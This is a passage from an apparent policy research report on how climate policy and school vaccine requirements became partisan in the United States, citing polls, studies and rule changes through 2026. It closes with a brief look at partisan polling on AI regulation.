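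Public opinion polarized later. Since 1973 the General Social Survey, an academic poll, has asked whether the government spends too little, too much or the right amount on the environment. McCright, Xiao and Dunlap analyzed the answers from 1974 to 2012. According to a summary in The Society Pages (2014), Democrats always wanted more spending than Republicans, but the gap held steady until 1990 and then grew substantially. In 1990 more than 70% of each party's supporters said the government spent too little. Over the next two decades, support for more spending stayed roughly level among Democrats and fell sharply among Republicans. Some of that fall may not be specific to the environment, because government spending in general also became less popular in the early 1990s.

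On climate change itself, Gallup's regular series starts in 1997. Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, give the share of each party's supporters who said that the effects of global warming had already begun:

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48% | 52% | 4 |
| 2001 | 49% | 61% | 12 |
| 2004 | 42% | 57% | 15 |
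| 2008 | 42% | 76% | 34 |
| 2010 | 29% | 70% | 41 |
| 2012 | 40% | 65% | 25 |
| 2016 | 41% | 75% | 34 |

Each poll interviewed only about 1,000 people, so small year-to-year changes mean little, but the longer trends are clear. Between 1997 and 2008 the gap grew mainly because Democrats became more convinced, the opposite of what happened with environmental spending. Between 2008 and 2010 both parties became more doubtful, Republicans by 13 points and Democrats by 6.

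Republicans and Democrats disagreed about news coverage of global warming earlier than about the warming itself. By 2004, Republicans were 38 points more likely than Democrats to say that the news exaggerated the seriousness of global warming, up from 10 points in 1997. The gap on whether the effects of warming had begun was only 15 points in 2004. Many Republicans had apparently stopped trusting the news media before they changed their minds about the climate.

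The partisan divide kept growing after 2016. In Gallup polling, the gap on whether global warming will pose a serious threat to people's own way of life rose from 15 points in 1997 to more than 50 in 2021. In a 2023 Pew survey, protecting the environment and dealing with climate change had the widest partisan gaps among 21 possible priorities for the president and Congress, at 47 and 46 points.

### Why the gap opened

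Researchers disagree about how much weight to give to industry, party leaders, the policies on offer and the wider separation of the parties.

Companies had a direct interest in the outcome. In 1989 a group of fossil fuel and manufacturing firms founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions before it disbanded in 2001. Conservative think tanks accepted industry money, hired scientists who doubted the mainstream view and published their arguments.

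Karol reports that in 1990 oil and gas donors gave 62% of their money to Republicans, and coal donors gave 59%. Democrats controlled both houses of Congress at the time, and other industries that wanted access to the majority, such as commercial banks, split their donations about evenly. Energy companies already leaned Republican, then, and over the following decades they moved overwhelmingly to that side. But donors often reward politicians who already agree with them. The figures also start in 1990, when Congress had been dividing for more than a decade, so they can't show whether the money or the votes moved first.

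Dunlap and colleagues emphasize the period after Barack Obama's election in 2008, when Americans for Prosperity and other groups funded by wealthy conservatives helped direct the Tea Party, a protest movement against Obama's policies, toward opposing climate legislation. The timing fits the sharp fall in Republican belief in climate change between 2008 and 2010. But the country was also in a severe recession, which probably explains why Democrats became more doubtful too.

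Industry campaigns may have worked mostly through politicians. McCright and colleagues interpret the spending series as voters following cues from their party's leaders. Abortion is a precedent. Karol points out that Republican voters were slightly more likely than Democrats to support abortion rights until the mid-1980s, well after Ronald Reagan and other Republican leaders had turned against those rights, so voters can't have driven the party's change of position.

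The best evidence that cues shape opinion on climate comes from the debate over the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that limited developed countries' emissions. The Clinton administration campaigned for it and conservative think tanks campaigned against it. Surveys before and after the debate found almost no change in overall opinion, because strong Democrats moved toward the administration's position while strong Republicans moved away from it. The party-first account predicts this result when leaders take opposing sides.

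The news media spread these cues. From the mid-1990s, many news reports gave climate scientists and skeptics similar prominence, as congressional hearings did. This balanced coverage may have helped create the partisan gap, but the gap kept growing after mainstream outlets largely abandoned the practice in 2003 and 2004.

Another explanation is that Republicans came to doubt climate change because they disliked the proposed remedies. Most climate policies involved regulation or more expensive energy, which were hard to reconcile with the party's support for small government. Republicans did support the Montreal Protocol, which regulated industry internationally, but replacing a few chemicals was much cheaper than replacing fossil fuels, so that support doesn't mean they would have accepted costly climate rules.

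Finally, the parties were separating on nearly everything. Conservative white Southerners were leaving the Democrats, and much of the country's energy production was in the South. In 1971 and 1972, energy and mining employed a slightly larger share of people in places represented by Democrats than in those represented by Republicans. By 2015 and 2016, the share was three times as large in places represented by Republicans.

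Karol tests this explanation by looking at states with one senator from each party. If the gap in Congress had grown because the parties now represented different places, these pairs should have kept voting alike. Instead, they diverged about as much as the Senate as a whole. Geography therefore can't be the main cause, although senators from the same state can still answer to different donors, activists and primary voters.

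General polarization can't explain why climate became more divisive than other issues. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010. In the 2010 poll, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' levels of worry was about twice as large for global warming as for the quality of the environment or illegal immigration, which had gaps of about the same size.

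### Heninger's case that it was avoidable

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the long-term consequences of AI, argues that none of these pressures made the division inevitable. He gives the history in *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, one of four essays based on a longer report. His thesis, summarized on the series page, *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, is that environmentalists and climate scientists allied with Democrats while Republicans were still receptive, and fossil fuel companies used the opening to ally with Republicans.

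The first alliance began in the early 1980s. When the Reagan administration cut a new center for climate research, Al Gore, a Democratic congressman who had studied under one of the first scientists to investigate global warming, led hearings against the cuts. Environmental groups made climate change a main cause after the hot, dry summer of 1988, partly because it connected their separate campaigns on forests, pollution and energy. Timothy Wirth, a Democratic senator, said openly that advocates of energy conservation should "ride the global warming issue" even if the theory turned out to be wrong. In 1992 the Sierra Club, a large conservation group, endorsed the Democratic ticket, which included Gore as the candidate for vice president.

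Heninger then describes two defeats that made the division worse. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). The tax covered even nuclear power and hydroelectricity, which emit little carbon. The administration granted exemptions to industries that complained, and each exemption weakened the bill and encouraged other industries to ask for one. The administration eventually abandoned the tax, and some members of Congress who had supported it suffered in the 1994 elections, when Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years.

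The second defeat was the Kyoto Protocol. Before the negotiations, the Senate resolved unanimously not to support a treaty that bound developed countries but not developing ones. The administration signed such a treaty anyway and never submitted it for ratification.

The alliance on the other side also took years to form. The George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank, published its first skeptical work on climate in 1991. Most other conservative think tanks had no public position until 1996 or 1997. Heninger takes this as evidence that environmentalists could still have won some of them over. He says he can't tell whether the think tanks led Republican politicians or followed them.

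In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger addresses his conclusions to other movements, including AI safety. He blames fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks more than environmentalists, but focuses on environmentalists because activists can control only their own choices. He also warns against learning too much from a single case.

Critics doubt that the report establishes its main claim. It documents what Gore and Clinton did but covers the choices of environmental organizations much less, and it offers little direct evidence that those organizations neglected Republicans or that Republicans would have responded to outreach. Heninger rules out several broad causes and concludes that individual decisions must explain the result, which is a weak argument when there are many possible causes. He also doesn't explain in detail what environmentalists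 should have done in the early 1990s or why it would have worked.

The critics offer another explanation, that fossil fuel companies and environmentalists had irreconcilable interests and each had enough power to capture a party. If so, the conflict intensified in the 1990s because that was when governments first proposed policies that threatened the companies' profits. Better relations with a few Republicans might have delayed the division without preventing it. Without Gore, perhaps neither party would have tried to do much about climate change.

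In a comment on Heninger's series, niawag, an environmental lobbyist from about 1990 to 2001, recalls successfully building bipartisan coalitions in Congress and alliances across ideological lines. That supports Heninger's claim that some Republicans were receptive, but contradicts his claim that environmentalists didn't approach them.

Karol also dates the alliance with Democrats earlier than Heninger does. The League of Conservation Voters endorsed Jimmy Carter in 1980 because it felt threatened by Reagan. The Sierra Club endorsed the Democrat Walter Mondale in 1984, eight years before the endorsement that Heninger treats as a departure. This suggests that the groups took sides partly in response to a Republican candidate who had sided with opponents of federal land protection.

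Heninger's account is most convincing on timing. Republican voters still supported environmental spending in 1990 and differed little from Democrats on global warming in 1997, so a wide public gap was not inevitable. The claim that environmentalists could have prevented that gap is much weaker.

### Other countries and Britain's Climate Change Act

Heninger's other main argument is that climate change divides the United States more deeply than most other countries. In 2021 Pew asked people in 17 advanced economies whether they would change how they lived and worked to reduce the effects of climate change. The left and right differed almost twice as much in the United States as in any other country surveyed. They did not differ significantly in seven places, including Britain, France and South Korea.

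A French reader objected, in the comments on *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, that France has no mainstream party like the American Republicans, so its parties have less to disagree about. The reply was that even France's far right accepts that climate change is a problem and supports international agreements on it. The reader largely agreed, but added that the French far right also supports abortion rights. The comparison with France still shows that a right-wing party doesn't have to reject climate policy, but it may not show what was possible in the United States, because the French right accepts much of what the left wants.

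Britain is a better test of how long agreement can last. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 under a Labour government, with Conservative support and only a handful of votes against. The Act set a legally binding emissions target for 2050, required governments to set emissions limits for each five-year period, and created an independent committee to advise on them. It survived 14 years of Conservative-led government from 2010. In 2019 a Conservative government tightened the 2050 target from an 80% cut to net zero.

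Heninger wrote in 2024 that Britain's Conservative Party had continued to support environmentalism. In October 2025 its new leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if the party returned to power. Theresa May, the former Conservative prime minister whose government had adopted the net zero target, criticized the pledge.

Pew had found no significant left–right gap in Britain only four years earlier, which suggests that public agreement is not enough to keep the parties in agreement. The poll doesn't prove that Conservative leaders moved before their voters, because Pew asked about personal sacrifice rather than the Act, and opinion may have changed since. Agreement between the parties had still protected the law for almost 17 years, through the period when a new policy is often easiest to abandon.

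### What happened to American climate rules

The 1970s and 1980s were the most active decades for federal environmental laws in the United States, according to *Climate Change, Governance Failures, and Public Administration* (Prakash, 2026). Heninger blames partisanship for the later slowdown. Another possible reason is that the early laws dealt with easier problems. Smog and burning rivers were visible and local, while the benefits of cutting carbon emissions are spread across the world.

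With Congress divided, presidents acted through agreements and agency rules that their successors could reverse. Obama joined the Paris Agreement, Trump withdrew, Biden rejoined, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025.

Carbon rules for power plants also changed from one administration to the next, as Mondaq's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) describes. The Obama administration's 2015 plan relied on shifting electricity generation to cleaner sources. The first Trump administration replaced it in 2019 with a narrower rule that covered only improvements at individual plants. In 2022 the Supreme Court rejected Obama's approach, and in 2024 the Biden administration issued a third version, based largely on capturing and storing carbon.

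On September 17, 2026, the EPA published a repeal of most of the 2024 version, effective November 16. The repeal removed all the 2024 requirements for existing plants and the strictest ones for new gas turbines, but left other standards for new plants in force, including some from 2015. These survived because the EPA based the repeal mainly on the cost and feasibility of particular requirements, not on a claim that it lacked authority over the plants' emissions. The agency proposed repealing them too on the same day, so they may not last long. A coalition of mostly Democratic states and cities challenged the September repeal in court on October 1, as Setty (2026) reported in *Blue States Fight EPA Rollback Of Power Plant Climate Rules*.

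The larger dispute is over the endangerment finding, the EPA's 2009 conclusion that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to regulate pollutants from vehicles once it makes such a finding, so the 2009 decision became the basis for most federal climate regulation. The finding remained in place through Trump's first term, but in February 2026, during his second, the EPA rescinded it and repealed all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, which the agency said would save more than $1.3 trillion (Oil & Gas Journal, *Health, environmental groups sue EPA over Trump administration change to climate rules*, 2026).

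The EPA changed its reasons for rescinding the endangerment finding between the proposal and the final rule. In its August 2025 proposal, it argued that climate science was too uncertain to support the finding, and relied partly on a report by five scientists whom the Department of Energy had recruited. A federal court later ruled that the group had broken the law on open meetings and balanced membership. *The Legal Case Against the EPA's Rescission of the Endangerment Finding* points out that the final rule contains no discussion of climate science. The rule rests mainly on the claim that the Clean Air Act doesn't give the agency authority to regulate greenhouse gases.

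The change of argument affects how long the policy could last. A future administration could answer a scientific argument by reviewing the science and making a new finding. But according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, if the courts accept that the Act doesn't cover greenhouse gases, future administrations could not regulate them under it. They would need a new law from Congress, which partisan division makes difficult to pass. The present administration could therefore restrict its successors more than the Obama administration restricted it.

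The EPA's repeal of its 2009 endangerment finding took effect on April 20 (Chemnick, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*, 2026). Twenty-four states, health and environmental groups, and an association of electric vehicle companies have challenged it. Some opponents also asked the EPA to reconsider. Parties then asked the court to delay the main written arguments, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). On October 5, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the repeal while a group of young plaintiffs pursued their case (Lotshaw, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment Finding*, 2026). The law firm Davis Polk expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court.

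States can also set climate rules, but those are under challenge too. California needs federal waivers to set its own vehicle standards, and the EPA sent several of those waivers to Congress for review. In November 2026, oil and gas groups were asking the appeals court to reverse preliminary injunctions in that dispute, Setty (2026) reported in *Fuel Groups Say Courts Must Stay Out Of Calif. Waiver Fight*.

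Legislation was somewhat harder to undo than agency rules, but it was still vulnerable. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered tax credits for clean energy, and every Republican in Congress voted against it. Much of the resulting investment went to Republican districts, and in August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal the credits prematurely. But in July 2025, all but two House Republicans voted for a budget law that cut many of the credits.

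That law ended the credits for buying electric cars after September 2025 and for home solar panels at the end of that year. Wind and solar farms could still qualify if construction began by July 4, 2026, or if they were running by the end of 2027. Credits for nuclear power, batteries, geothermal energy and carbon capture lasted longer. Most of these had support from Republicans or from industries close to the party, while wind power and electric cars had become more closely associated with Democrats.

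Energy Star, a voluntary EPA label for efficient products, is a smaller program that shows a similar pattern. Prakash notes that it survived the Trump administration's attempt to end its funding because industry objected. Companies that use the label to sell appliances had more reason to defend it than power companies had to defend a rule that required them to install expensive equipment.

### The missing record of hostility

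Opinion on climate change stayed divided along party lines when public attention fell. The recession pushed the issue down the political agenda after 2008, and the partisan gap over whether the effects of climate change had begun narrowed from 41 points to 25 by 2012, about where it had been in 2006. The gap was back to 40 points by 2014, and at no point had it returned to its 1997 level of 4 points.

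It is unknown whether hostility followed the same course, because there seems to be no comparable series of ratings that American supporters and opponents of climate policy gave each other. Huddart Kennedy and colleagues found mutual dislike between the two sides on decarbonization, but their survey can't show when it began. German surveys of hostility over climate are a poor guide to the United States, where climate opinions coincide so closely with party. Even with a new American survey, it would be difficult to separate dislike of climate activists from dislike of Democrats.

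The American record therefore supports the first and last steps of the argument that disagreement leads to repeal, but not the steps between them. Positions diverged in Congress first and among voters later, and rules were repealed when the other party governed. The EPA could withdraw the endangerment finding because an election had changed who ran the agency, and it could have done so even without hostility between Democratic and Republican voters.

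## Vaccines as a case

American states require vaccination for school attendance, and as recently as 2019 large majorities of both parties' supporters approved. Vaccination is a better test than environmental policy of whether a rule can become partisan after decades of agreement, because the parties in Congress already differed somewhat over the environment in 1970.

### Hepatitis B and HPV

In the 1990s the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended vaccinating all children against hepatitis B, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause liver cancer. States steadily added the vaccine to their school requirements without political controversy. In 2006 the CDC recommended vaccinating girls of 11 and 12 against human papillomavirus (HPV), which is also sexually transmitted and causes cervical cancer. Dozens of state legislatures considered requiring that vaccine, and all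 but one rejected the idea.

In *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (2013), Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studied public disputes over risk, traced the difference to how each vaccine reached the public. State health boards had approved the hepatitis B vaccine under powers that legislatures had given them long before. Interest groups had little reason to get involved because there was no vote to fight over. Most parents first heard about that vaccine from their child's pediatrician, whereas parents first heard about the HPV vaccine from news reports of a political fight.

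Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, blame three decisions by Merck, which made the HPV vaccine Gardasil:

- Merck asked for fast-track approval, which is reserved for treatments of serious diseases. Only cervical cancer qualified, so regulators at first approved the vaccine only for females, and headlines asked whether it would make girls promiscuous.
- It paid for a campaign for school mandates by Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion.
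- It agreed to make large campaign contributions to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who then required the vaccine by executive order. After reporters discovered the contributions, the Texas legislature overturned the order before anyone had received a shot under it.

Merck was in a hurry because GlaxoSmithKline was about to launch a rival vaccine. An ordinary review would have taken about three years longer and covered boys as well. Religious conservative groups had publicly promised not to oppose approval if nobody tried to make the vaccine mandatory.

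Experiments support part of this explanation. People who valued traditional gender roles and individual choice thought the HPV vaccine was riskier than people with more egalitarian views did, and balanced scientific information pushed the two groups further apart. But when nothing suggested that groups were in conflict over the vaccine, both trusted the experts.

The two vaccines also differed in ways unrelated to Merck's campaign. Hepatitis B spreads through blood and from mother to baby as well as through sex, and the vaccine was for both sexes, so parents could accept it without thinking about a daughter's sex life. Around 90% of children received the hepatitis B vaccine, while by 2013 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed the HPV series. That gap is hard to interpret because schools required the hepatitis B vaccine but mostly did not require the HPV vaccine, which would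 have produced a gap even without controversy.

Rhode Island is a closer comparison because it involves the same vaccine. The state added the HPV vaccine to its school requirements in 2015 through the ordinary administrative process. But Rhode Island is only one state, and a heavily Democratic one, and the national dispute was already nine years old by then. Kahan's comparison is good evidence that a vaccine against a sexually transmitted disease need not cause a political fight, but it can't show how much of the HPV dispute Merck could have prevented.

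The HPV dispute also didn't follow party lines closely. A Republican governor popular with religious conservatives issued the Texas order, and a legislature controlled by his party overturned it.

### When the parties separated

In 2013 Kahan worried that routine childhood vaccines could also become a partisan issue. Commentators had begun to describe vaccine refusal as part of a general distrust of science, along with doubts about evolution and climate change. He thought this was false and might teach people to see vaccination as partisan. That year his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2013), published data showing that more conservative people worried slightly more about childhood vaccines, but the difference was tiny compared with the differences over politically contested risks.

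Political scientists have not settled exactly when that changed. Jones and McDermott, in *The Evolution and Polarization of Public Opinion on Vaccines*, reviewed polls taken mainly between 2001 and 2021 and found that opinions were mostly unrelated to party until about 2008. *Using Panel Data to Analyze Partisan Changes in Vaccine Opinions*, a preprint posted in August 2026, places the change later. It describes vaccine skepticism in the early 2010s as either unrelated to party or slightly more common on the cultural left, and as substantially more common among Republicans by the early 2020s. When a gap is as small as it was in the early 2010s, its direction can depend on the poll question. Later movement is easier to see. In Gallup's series on the importance of vaccinating children, Democrats' views stayed the same while Republicans' support fell, according to Good Authority's *How the GOP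 became the party of vaccine hesitancy* (2024).

Vaccine skepticism among Republicans can rise because Republicans change their minds, or because skeptics join the party and people who trust vaccines leave it. Only a panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, can distinguish the two, so the August preprint uses the ANES panel of 2016 to 2020. This panel also makes it possible to examine whether the parties began to diverge before COVID-19.

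According to the preprint, leaders' cues may not fully explain the shift, because Republican leaders were inconsistent about vaccines. Trump had posted messages against vaccination on Twitter, but his administration sponsored the development of the COVID-19 vaccines, and in March 2021 he urged Americans to take them.

A second preprint, *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026), posted a day later, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Researchers gave American adults information about a new vaccine, misinformation about it, or misinformation followed by a correction from Democratic or Republican leaders. The misinformation made the vaccine seem more harmful, with no significant difference between the parties. The correction helped only when it came from leaders of the respondent's own party, and it helped Democrats and Republicans about equally.

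This experiment shows what leaders can do, but not that they caused the shift. Still, the two preprints are easier to reconcile than they look. If Republicans accept reassurance mainly from Republicans, occasional or contradictory reassurance could leave doubts uncorrected, and skepticism could spread without any consistent message against vaccination.

Some evidence suggests that during the pandemic, people changed their views on vaccines rather than their parties. Lunz Trujillo, Green and colleagues (2024), in *COVID-19 Spillover Effects onto General Vaccine Attitudes*, followed 1,001 Americans from December 2020 to March 2022. Neither skepticism about vaccines nor reluctance to take a COVID-19 vaccine predicted a change in party identification. Fifteen months may be too short to detect slow movement between parties, and the pattern could have been different in earlier years.

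### The first months of the pandemic

Republicans and Democrats were moving apart on COVID-19 vaccines before any existed. Fridman, Gershon and Gneezy (2021), in *COVID-19 and vaccine hesitancy*, surveyed an online panel of Americans six times between March and August 2020. In the first survey, before any state had told residents to stay at home, Democrats rated a future COVID-19 vaccine 5.39 on a scale from 1 to 7 and Republicans rated it 4.57. Republicans then became less favorable while Democrats stayed about the same, so the gap grew by about 0.11 points with each survey. Intentions to get a flu shot diverged at a similar rate. The researchers had expected the disease to make everyone more favorable to vaccination.

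Fridman and colleagues classified people by the party they named in March, so the growing gap reflects changed opinions. However, the panel consisted of paid volunteers, and many dropped out. The first survey had 1,018 participants, and later ones had between 608 and 762.

In *Politicization of a Pathogen*, Relihan, Holman and colleagues (2023) used a nationally representative sample and data on which party people had supported at least three months before the pandemic. They interviewed 6,514 people in March and April 2020 and 5,661 of them again that fall. Republicans and Democrats grew further apart on fear of the virus, on the perceived risk of dying from it and, most of all, on precautions such as wearing masks. They hardly differed on the perceived risk of catching seasonal flu. Combined with the results on flu shots, this suggests that politics affected people's willingness to get the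 flu vaccine more than it affected their beliefs about flu.

People who had identified more strongly as Republicans before the pandemic were less likely to plan to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Among Republicans, those who had voted for Trump in 2016 were less likely than the rest. But when Relihan and colleagues adjusted for religion, trust in scientists and belief in conspiracies, the relationship with party shrank by about four-fifths and was no longer statistically significant.

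Party may have had little effect of its own. Or people may have lost trust in scientists because of their party, in which case the adjustment removed part of the effect it was supposed to test. The researchers measured trust and conspiracy beliefs only in the fall, at the same time as vaccine intentions, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

### A change of president

When Joe Biden was inaugurated on January 20, 2021, a Democrat took charge of vaccines developed under a Republican. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Politics in Public Health*, treated the change of president as a natural experiment. They compared places that had voted for Trump with those that had voted for Biden, both before and after the inauguration.

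The first comparison used state surveys from January 6–18 and February 3–15. The share of people refusing a vaccine fell in almost every state, but it fell more where Biden had done better. It fell by over 8 percentage points in California and about 3 in Texas. The fall was 0.056 points smaller for each additional point in Trump's margin over Biden. At that rate, refusal would have fallen about 2.2 points less in a state Trump won by 20 points than in one Biden won by 20.

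The second comparison used daily vaccination records for people aged 65 and over in 2,711 counties. Fan and colleagues estimated

log(daily vaccination rate) = β × (Trump's margin) × (1 after the inauguration, 0 before) + controls

where the controls included vaccine supply, local infections and the characteristics of each county. Their main estimate of β was −0.879, with the margin expressed as a fraction. For the same two 20-point margins, daily vaccination in the Trump county would be about 30% lower, relative to the Biden county, than before the inauguration. The gap between counties had been stable until then and widened sharply on January 23. It widened most in counties that had voted for the same party in every presidential election since 2000.

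These figures describe areas, not individuals, and an area's figure can change without its Republicans behaving differently. In a heavily Democratic county, Democrats alone could have produced most of the change. States were also opening vaccination to older residents on different dates that winter, and the controls may not fully account for this. The study covers only a month, and the county figures cover only older people, who tend to be more attached to their parties than the young.

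Fan and colleagues also attribute about 80% of the difference between states to distrust of the government and of the vaccines. They seem to have reached that number by adding the results for the two reasons, which would double-count anyone who gave both.

If the main result is right, a new president widened the partisan gap within days, although the vaccines had not changed. The gap grew because willingness to get vaccinated rose faster in Democratic areas, while refusal was falling almost everywhere.

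UC San Diego's *Republicans Became More Vaccine Hesitant as the Coronavirus Pandemic Unfolded* reports that by April 2021, 67% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans had told the pollster Monmouth that they had received at least one shot, and 43% of Republicans had said they would probably never get one. The parties were still far apart in September 2025, when Morning Consult (2025) found that 81% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans considered the COVID-19 vaccine important. The gap was a little over half as large for the measles and whooping cough vaccines.

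### From COVID-19 to school requirements

Lunz Trujillo and colleagues expected opinions about COVID-19 vaccines to affect opinions about other vaccines because COVID-19 vaccines were constantly in the news, aroused strong feelings and resembled the others. Arguments that apply to all vaccines, such as that nobody should have to be vaccinated, should also spread more easily than arguments about one vaccine, such as that it was tested too quickly.

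Their surveys, most with more than 20,000 respondents, do show the parties moving apart on vaccines in general after December 2020, mostly because Democrats became less skeptical. Republicans ended up about as skeptical as they started. Between the winters of 2020–21 and 2021–22, Democrats also became more likely to plan on getting a flu shot, while Republicans became less likely to.

Among 397 people who answered the relevant questions in both December 2020 and March 2022, those who were initially reluctant to take a COVID-19 vaccine became more skeptical of vaccines in general than others with the same party identification. This is the most direct evidence of spillover, although the sample is small.

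In April 2020, people who said they would refuse a COVID-19 vaccine were 41 percentage points more likely to say they would refuse a vaccine against Lyme disease, which was still in trials. Neither vaccine was available yet, so many of these respondents may simply have distrusted new vaccines. Lunz Trujillo and colleagues also found in an experiment that reminding people of COVID-19 mandates increased support for childhood vaccines and school requirements. They call the experiment somewhat inconclusive, but it does not support the idea that any mention of a disputed mandate turns people against older mandates.

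Support for school vaccine requirements fell during the pandemic, from 82% in 2019 to 70% in 2023, almost entirely because Republicans changed their minds, according to Pew polls quoted in ACA Signups' *Pew Research confirms the GOP now officially owns the anti-vaxx movement*. Medical Economics (2025) reports similar changes in support for letting parents refuse vaccination on personal or philosophical grounds.

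| Position | Year | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools should require vaccination | 2019 | 79% | About 85% | About 6 |
| Schools should require vaccination | 2023 | 57% | 85% | 28 |
| Parents may refuse on philosophical grounds | 2019 | 16% | 12% | 4 |
| Parents may refuse on philosophical grounds | 2025 | 44% | 22% | 22 |

Pew reported no meaningful change among Democrats between 2019 and 2023, so the first gap is an approximation. The 2025 figures on exemptions appear to come from an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey (2025) that asked only 538 people such questions, so the percentages for each party could be several points off.

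The public as a whole still supported the vaccines themselves, but fewer people supported requiring them. In the same 2025 poll, 84% wanted public funds to pay for free or discounted measles, mumps and rubella vaccines, compared with 81% in 2019. When Annenberg asked about requiring those vaccines for school, 63% were in favor in January 2023 and 66% in January 2025. Annenberg let people answer "not sure", so its percentages aren't comparable with Pew's, but they suggest that overall support for the requirement stopped falling without returning to its earlier level.

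### Which requirements held

The newest vaccine requirements ended first, starting while the party that had introduced them was still in power. The Supreme Court blocked the Biden administration's vaccinate-or-test rule for large employers in January 2022. Congress ended the military's COVID-19 mandate that December, and the administration dropped its requirement for federal employees in 2023.

The older rules came under pressure after Trump returned to office in 2025 and made Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime vaccine critic, health secretary. That June, Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines and chose replacements. The CDC then accepted the new panel's advice to end its universal recommendation of the COVID-19 vaccine and leave the choice to individuals. In a Pew survey reported by The 19th (2025), 44% of Americans had heard nothing at all about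 the changes.

In December 2025 the panel also voted to stop recommending hepatitis B vaccination at birth for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus. This vaccine, Kahan's example of quiet agreement, had become controversial after some three decades. In January 2026 the CDC shortened its list of vaccines recommended for every child. Medical organizations challenged the administration's vaccine changes in court.

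States decide which vaccines schools require, whatever the federal government recommends. In September 2025 Florida's surgeon general announced that he wanted to end all of the state's school vaccine mandates. His department could remove four by itself, including the one for hepatitis B, because it had imposed them by regulation. The requirements for measles, polio and several other diseases were set by statute, so only the legislature could repeal them. The administrative route that Kahan recommended can keep a new rule out of politics, but it also lets a later administration remove the rule without a legislative vote.

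West Virginia had allowed only medical exemptions. Its Republican governor ordered officials to accept religious objections in January 2025, but two months later the state's House of Delegates, which Republicans also controlled, voted down a bill to put that exemption into law. The order then led to a long court fight.

At the end of 2025, every state still required some vaccines for school. Several Democratic-led states had also begun issuing their own recommendations instead of relying on the CDC's. A requirement can lose much of its effect if parents can easily opt out, so growing support for philosophical exemptions may threaten these rules as much as repeal would.

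### Arguments that persuade and divide

Public health campaigns may have helped turn disagreement about COVID-19 vaccines into dislike. Researchers in Japan surveyed more than 13,000 adults in eight countries, including the United States, in four rounds between July 2023 and April 2024. According to the University of Osaka's *The price of persuasion* (2025), people who supported vaccination to protect themselves, avoid harming others, protect society or follow social norms were more willing to be vaccinated. They also felt more negatively about people who disagreed, especially if they themselves were already pro-vaccination.

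Asako Miura, the senior author, suggests that people who consider vaccination a moral duty may see those who refuse as irresponsible or threatening. Filsinger and Freitag made a similar suggestion about Europe. But the Osaka researchers asked people for their own reasons rather than randomly assigning them different messages. People who already disliked vaccine opponents may have been more likely to call vaccination a duty, so the results don't show that a campaign based on duty would increase hostility.

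Penalties were an exception. People who cited them as a reason were no more willing to be vaccinated, but they were less hostile to the other side. Miura thinks penalties may settle concerns about fairness that would otherwise make people hostile to individuals. People who get vaccinated mainly to avoid a penalty might also sympathize more with those who refuse.

Compulsion seems to affect the unvaccinated differently. *How perceived coercion polarizes unvaccinated people*, a study of three countries including the United States, found that people who felt pressured to get vaccinated believed more conspiracy theories about vaccines. Among the unvaccinated, those beliefs were associated with greater hostility toward vaccinated people. A penalty might therefore reduce resentment among the vaccinated and increase it among the unvaccinated, though this study is also correlational.

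### Hostility and the partisan gap

Hostility between the vaccine camps and the partisan gap over mandates probably didn't rise and fall at roughly the same time, as they should have if the hostility had caused the gap. In Switzerland, hostility over vaccination weakened between early 2022 and late 2023. In the United States, the gap over school requirements was more than four times as wide in 2023 as in 2019, and overall support for the requirements had barely changed by early 2025.

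This comparison uses two countries with very different parties, the United States and Switzerland, because no published survey appears to have tracked both hostility and the partisan gap in the same place. American hostility may have lasted longer than Swiss hostility. It may also have faded while the partisan gap remained, which would be consistent with theories of party identity.

Vaccinated people were more hostile than unvaccinated people in both Europe and the United States, but support for school vaccine requirements fell mainly among Republicans, who were less likely to be vaccinated. Democrats' support did not change. Dislike of vaccinated people is therefore unlikely to have caused the fall, although dislike of the Democratic Party could have contributed.

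Distrust of the institutions behind the rules fits the American evidence better. In 2022, unvaccinated Americans directed far more of their hate at the government than at vaccinated people. A Pew researcher told The 19th that Republicans' confidence in scientists and opinion of the CDC had fallen much more than Democrats' since the pandemic.

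## What polls show about AI regulation by party

Most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States want the government to regulate AI. The partisan gap in opinions about AI ranges from 1 percentage point to more than 30, depending on the question.

### How the question changes the gap

The parties are closest on broad safeguards. In a May 2026 poll of registered voters, more than three-quarters of each party's supporters said AI rules should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation (Fox News, 2026). When Fox News asked in 2023 how important federal regulation of AI was, the parties were 11 points apart. The Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports similar agreement on creating a federal agency for AI and on requiring new programs to pass a government test before they are used to decide matters such as hiring or insurance claims.

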